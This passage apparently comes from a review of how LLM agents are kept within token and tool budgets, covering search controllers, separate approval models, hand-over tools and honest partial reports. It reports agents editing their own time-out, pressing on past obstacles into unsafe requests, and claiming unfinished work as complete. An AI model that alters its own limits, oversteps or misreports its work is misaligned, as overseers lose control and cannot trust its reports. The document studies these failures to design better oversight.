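Li and colleagues built one such method, the Budget-Aware Value Tree (BAVT), for questions that require several searches. The software keeps a tree of partial lines of enquiry. After each step, the same language model acts as a critic and scores how much that step added, rather than the whole line of enquiry, because models tend to be overconfident about their own work. The software continues the same line if the step added something, and otherwise prompts the model to try a different approach. Once the score passes a threshold, it prompts the model for an answer.

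The remaining budget determines which line to continue. If *V*ᵢ is the value of line *i* and *r* the effective share of the budget left, the probability of choosing it is

*P*(*i*) = *V*ᵢ^(1/*r*) / Σⱼ *V*ⱼ^(1/*r*).

If two lines have values of 0.8 and 0.4, the software picks the better one 67% of the time with the full budget left, 80% with half left, and 99.9% with a tenth left. If the budget is nearly gone and there is still no answer, the software makes the model answer from the most promising line.

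Across four sets of questions, BAVT with 5 searches gave exactly the right answer 33.8% of the time with the model GPT-OSS-20B. Voting over repeated independent attempts scored 19.4% with 5 searches and 33.4% with 20. In a further test with 10 searches, voting scored 26.8% and a tree with random choices scored 21.5%. Adding the critic to the tree raised its score to 30.9%, and then adding the budget rule raised it to 38.8%.

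Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, make the choice more explicit. At each step, their controller compares searching, breaking the question into parts, and answering. In simplified form, each action's score is

max(0, progress + structure − penalty) / cost.

"Progress" is the critic's estimate, and "structure" covers signs such as a missing link between two facts or a search that repeats itself. The penalty discourages further searching as the budget tightens. After the search ends, a fixed rule can correct the form of the answer, for example by changing a wrong "yes" to "no", but only if the evidence already supports the change.

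With Qwen3-32B, this method beat BAVT in 15 of 16 combinations of question set and budget, and beat Liu and colleagues' BATS in 10 of 16. The budgets were only one to three tool calls, whereas Li and colleagues had tested BAVT with 5 to 20. Results with a larger model were mixed. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the improvement over BAVT is 15% to 40% in one of the paper's comparisons and 6% to 18% in another.

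Removing the budget penalty lowered the average F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, from 0.52 to 0.38. This was the largest drop, but removing any other component lowered the score to about 0.40, so the penalty isn't clearly more important than the rest. A larger budget didn't always help. On one question set, the score rose from 0.46 with the smallest budget to 0.60 with the second largest, then fell to 0.56 with the largest.

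Both papers tested short factual questions, where an agent can abandon one line of search without having to undo anything. But a coding agent has to restore its files before it tries another approach, and an agent that has sent an email can't take it back.

### Who may extend the budget?

A limit isn't hard if the agent can raise it, as the AI Scientist did when it edited its time-out. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a way to prevent this. A goal keeps Codex working across many turns, and the model may mark the goal complete when the evidence supports that. Only the user or the surrounding software can pause the goal, resume it or declare its budget exhausted.

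Ramp tested letting the agent decide whether to continue or stop when it reached its token limit. The agent chose to continue 97% of the time when the prompt presented continuing as the default, and 79% of the time when the wording was neutral. The state of the code was the same in both cases, so the wording influenced the decision.

Ramp then had a separate model, the controller, decide whether to approve more budget. It received the task, the tokens used, the files changed, the tests run and the commands executed, but not the coding agent's opinion of its own work. Approval scored 1 if the run then succeeded and 0 if it failed, while denial always scored ½. The controller should therefore approve when the chance of success is above one half. Ramp used 100 runs that had reached the limit, half of which would have succeeded with more budget.

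| Controller | Accuracy from the snapshot alone | Told that about half succeed | With bad advice | With good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 52% | 6% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 56% | 20% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 58% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 60% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 62% | 52% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 61% | 34% | 90% |

When the six controllers saw only the snapshot, just Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did clearly better than guessing. Separating the controller from the agent therefore removes a conflict of interest but doesn't ensure good judgement. Ramp Labs says that four of the controllers approved almost every request, but its accuracy figures imply that those four approved only 53% to 59% of requests. All six made the right decision every time when Ramp supplied each run's probability of success, so their difficulty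 was in estimating that probability, not in the arithmetic.

The advice was a short recommendation from "a colleague". Most controllers followed it whether it was right or wrong. Even so, on these figures Haiku 4.5 does better with advice than without it if the adviser is right more than 56% of the time. The danger is an adviser with an interest in the outcome, such as the coding agent itself, so the controller shouldn't read the agent's argument for continuing.

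Ramp's threshold of one half also suits few real decisions. If a finished task is worth *V* and an extension costs *c*, the extension is worth approving when the chance of success exceeds *c*/*V*. On Claude Opus 5.5, a 50,000-token extension costs at most $1. For a repair worth $20, that extension is worth approving at any chance of success above 5%, so an agent that nearly always continues may be right. This holds only if the extension has a fixed size, but in Ramp's test an approved run could continue until it finished.

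A person can make the decision instead, but people have limited attention. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how many questions an agent may ask the user. With a limit of one question per conversation, 94% of requests were clarifications, compared with 76% without a limit, mostly because the limit removed later requests. Once the agent reaches the limit, it receives a notice, covering only optional questions, to proceed with the information it has, the default policy and its own judgement. Requests for permission need to be exempt from such a limit, or an agent that has run out of questions will have to guess whether it may take an action such as deleting a database.

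### What happens when the budget is gone

Stopping the agent abruptly when the budget runs out is the simplest way to end a run and the only one that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but it can leave files half-edited and good work unsubmitted.

A partial report preserves more. Codex doesn't count reaching the budget as completing the goal. The agent should instead stop substantive work, summarise its progress and obstacles, and name the next useful step. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, notes that the software gives these instructions in a separate prompt inserted at the end of a turn. Some tokens must be reserved for the report. If one step can use up to *s* tokens and the report needs *w*, the software should ask for the report when no more than *s* + *w* remain. With steps of up to 8,000 tokens and a report of 4,000, that threshold is 12,000. Anthropic's minimum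 budget of 20,000 would then leave only 8,000 for the work, so very small budgets suit only tasks with small steps.

An agent's progress report may be wrong. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that most of the agents it tested reported progress far less reliably during a task than at the end. In the most extreme case, the agent reported properly 97.4% of the time at completion and 8.2% at earlier checkpoints. The software running the agent should therefore supplement the report with facts it can record itself, such as which files changed and which tests passed.

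A request for more budget makes sense when the agent is making progress and the rest of the task is predictable. Lin and colleagues found that agents underestimate the tokens they still need, so the person or controller deciding on a request should expect more to follow. Ramp's agents never asked for more budget, so the software should prompt for a decision automatically when an agent reaches its limit.

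When more budget can't help, it is better for the agent to hand the task to a person. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) placed twelve kinds of obstacle in otherwise solvable coding tasks and ran eight models on them, producing 19,371 trajectories. In nearly every run that needed outside help, the agent collected enough evidence to recognize this, usually within a few steps. A third of these runs still continued until the budget ran out. Every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. That is not very surprising, since most of each run came after that point, but it does show that agents had an opportunity to stop before they did anything unsafe. Chen and colleagues recommend an explicit tool for handing over the task, along with support for the report the agent leaves behind. The agent should be able to use that tool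 at any time, even with budget left.

### Why "not finished" must be acceptable

An agent that can report only success or failure has a reason to claim success. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined runs in which agents hadn't completed the reviews they were asked to do. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these runs, didn't disclose the gap in 27.5%, and admitted that the work was incomplete in about a fifth.

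Some false claims are hard to spot. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it collected overstated success. In one case, an agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. Two tests passed and the agent announced that all tasks were complete, but under one condition its code returned before checking the indexes.

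The overclaiming study suggests that training may cause this, because an evaluator who can't see all the work may rate an honest partial report below a false claim of completeness. A simple model shows what a better scoring rule needs. Suppose an agent that hasn't finished earns *h* for saying so. A false claim of success earns 1 if nobody notices and −*P* if somebody does, which happens with probability *d*. Honesty then pays when

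*h* > 1 − *d*(1 + *P*).

If both *h* and *P* are zero, a false claim has a higher expected reward than honesty unless the checks catch every false claim. With *h* = 0.2 and *P* = 1, honesty has the higher expected reward once the checks catch more than 40% of false claims.

The credit for honesty can also be too high. An agent that earns 0.5 for stopping has no reason to continue when its chance of success is 40%. Combining a small credit with a substantial penalty for false claims, or giving more credit for useful partial work than for an empty report, avoids most of this problem. No study covered here has tested such a rule on agents near the end of a budget.

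### Matching failures to design choices

| Failure | Design choice | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One command or helper uses up the whole budget | Limits on each command, and a shared or split budget for helpers | Follows from how the limits work; no comparative tests |
| The agent ignores the meter | A hard limit in software, or training that penalises overspending | Good for training, from two small models; Ramp's negative result comes from a company with an interest in it |
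| The limit cuts the agent off before it submits its work | A count of remaining calls with advice, and a reserve for the final report | Moderate for the count, which raised accuracy in several tests; the reserve is untested |
| The agent wastes searches on dead ends | Software that weighs further search against answering | Moderate for short factual questions; mixed with a larger model |
| The agent approves its own extensions | A separate controller or a person decides | Moderate that agents mostly approve; weak that a controller judges well |
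| The controller follows bad advice | Recorded facts and measured success rates instead of the agent's opinion | Large effects, but from one company's set of 100 runs |
| The agent changes its limit | A limit stored where the agent can't edit it | Few documented cases, but the remedy is direct |
| Urgent warnings encourage rule-breaking | A plain count without threats | Weak; hiding pressure clearly helped one model of three |
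| The agent keeps trying when only outside help would work | A hand-over tool available throughout the run | Strong that agents persist; weaker that the tool is enough |
| The agent reports unfinished work as complete | Credit for honest partial reports, checks on claims, and a separate record of budget stops | Strong that false claims are common; the scoring rule is untested |
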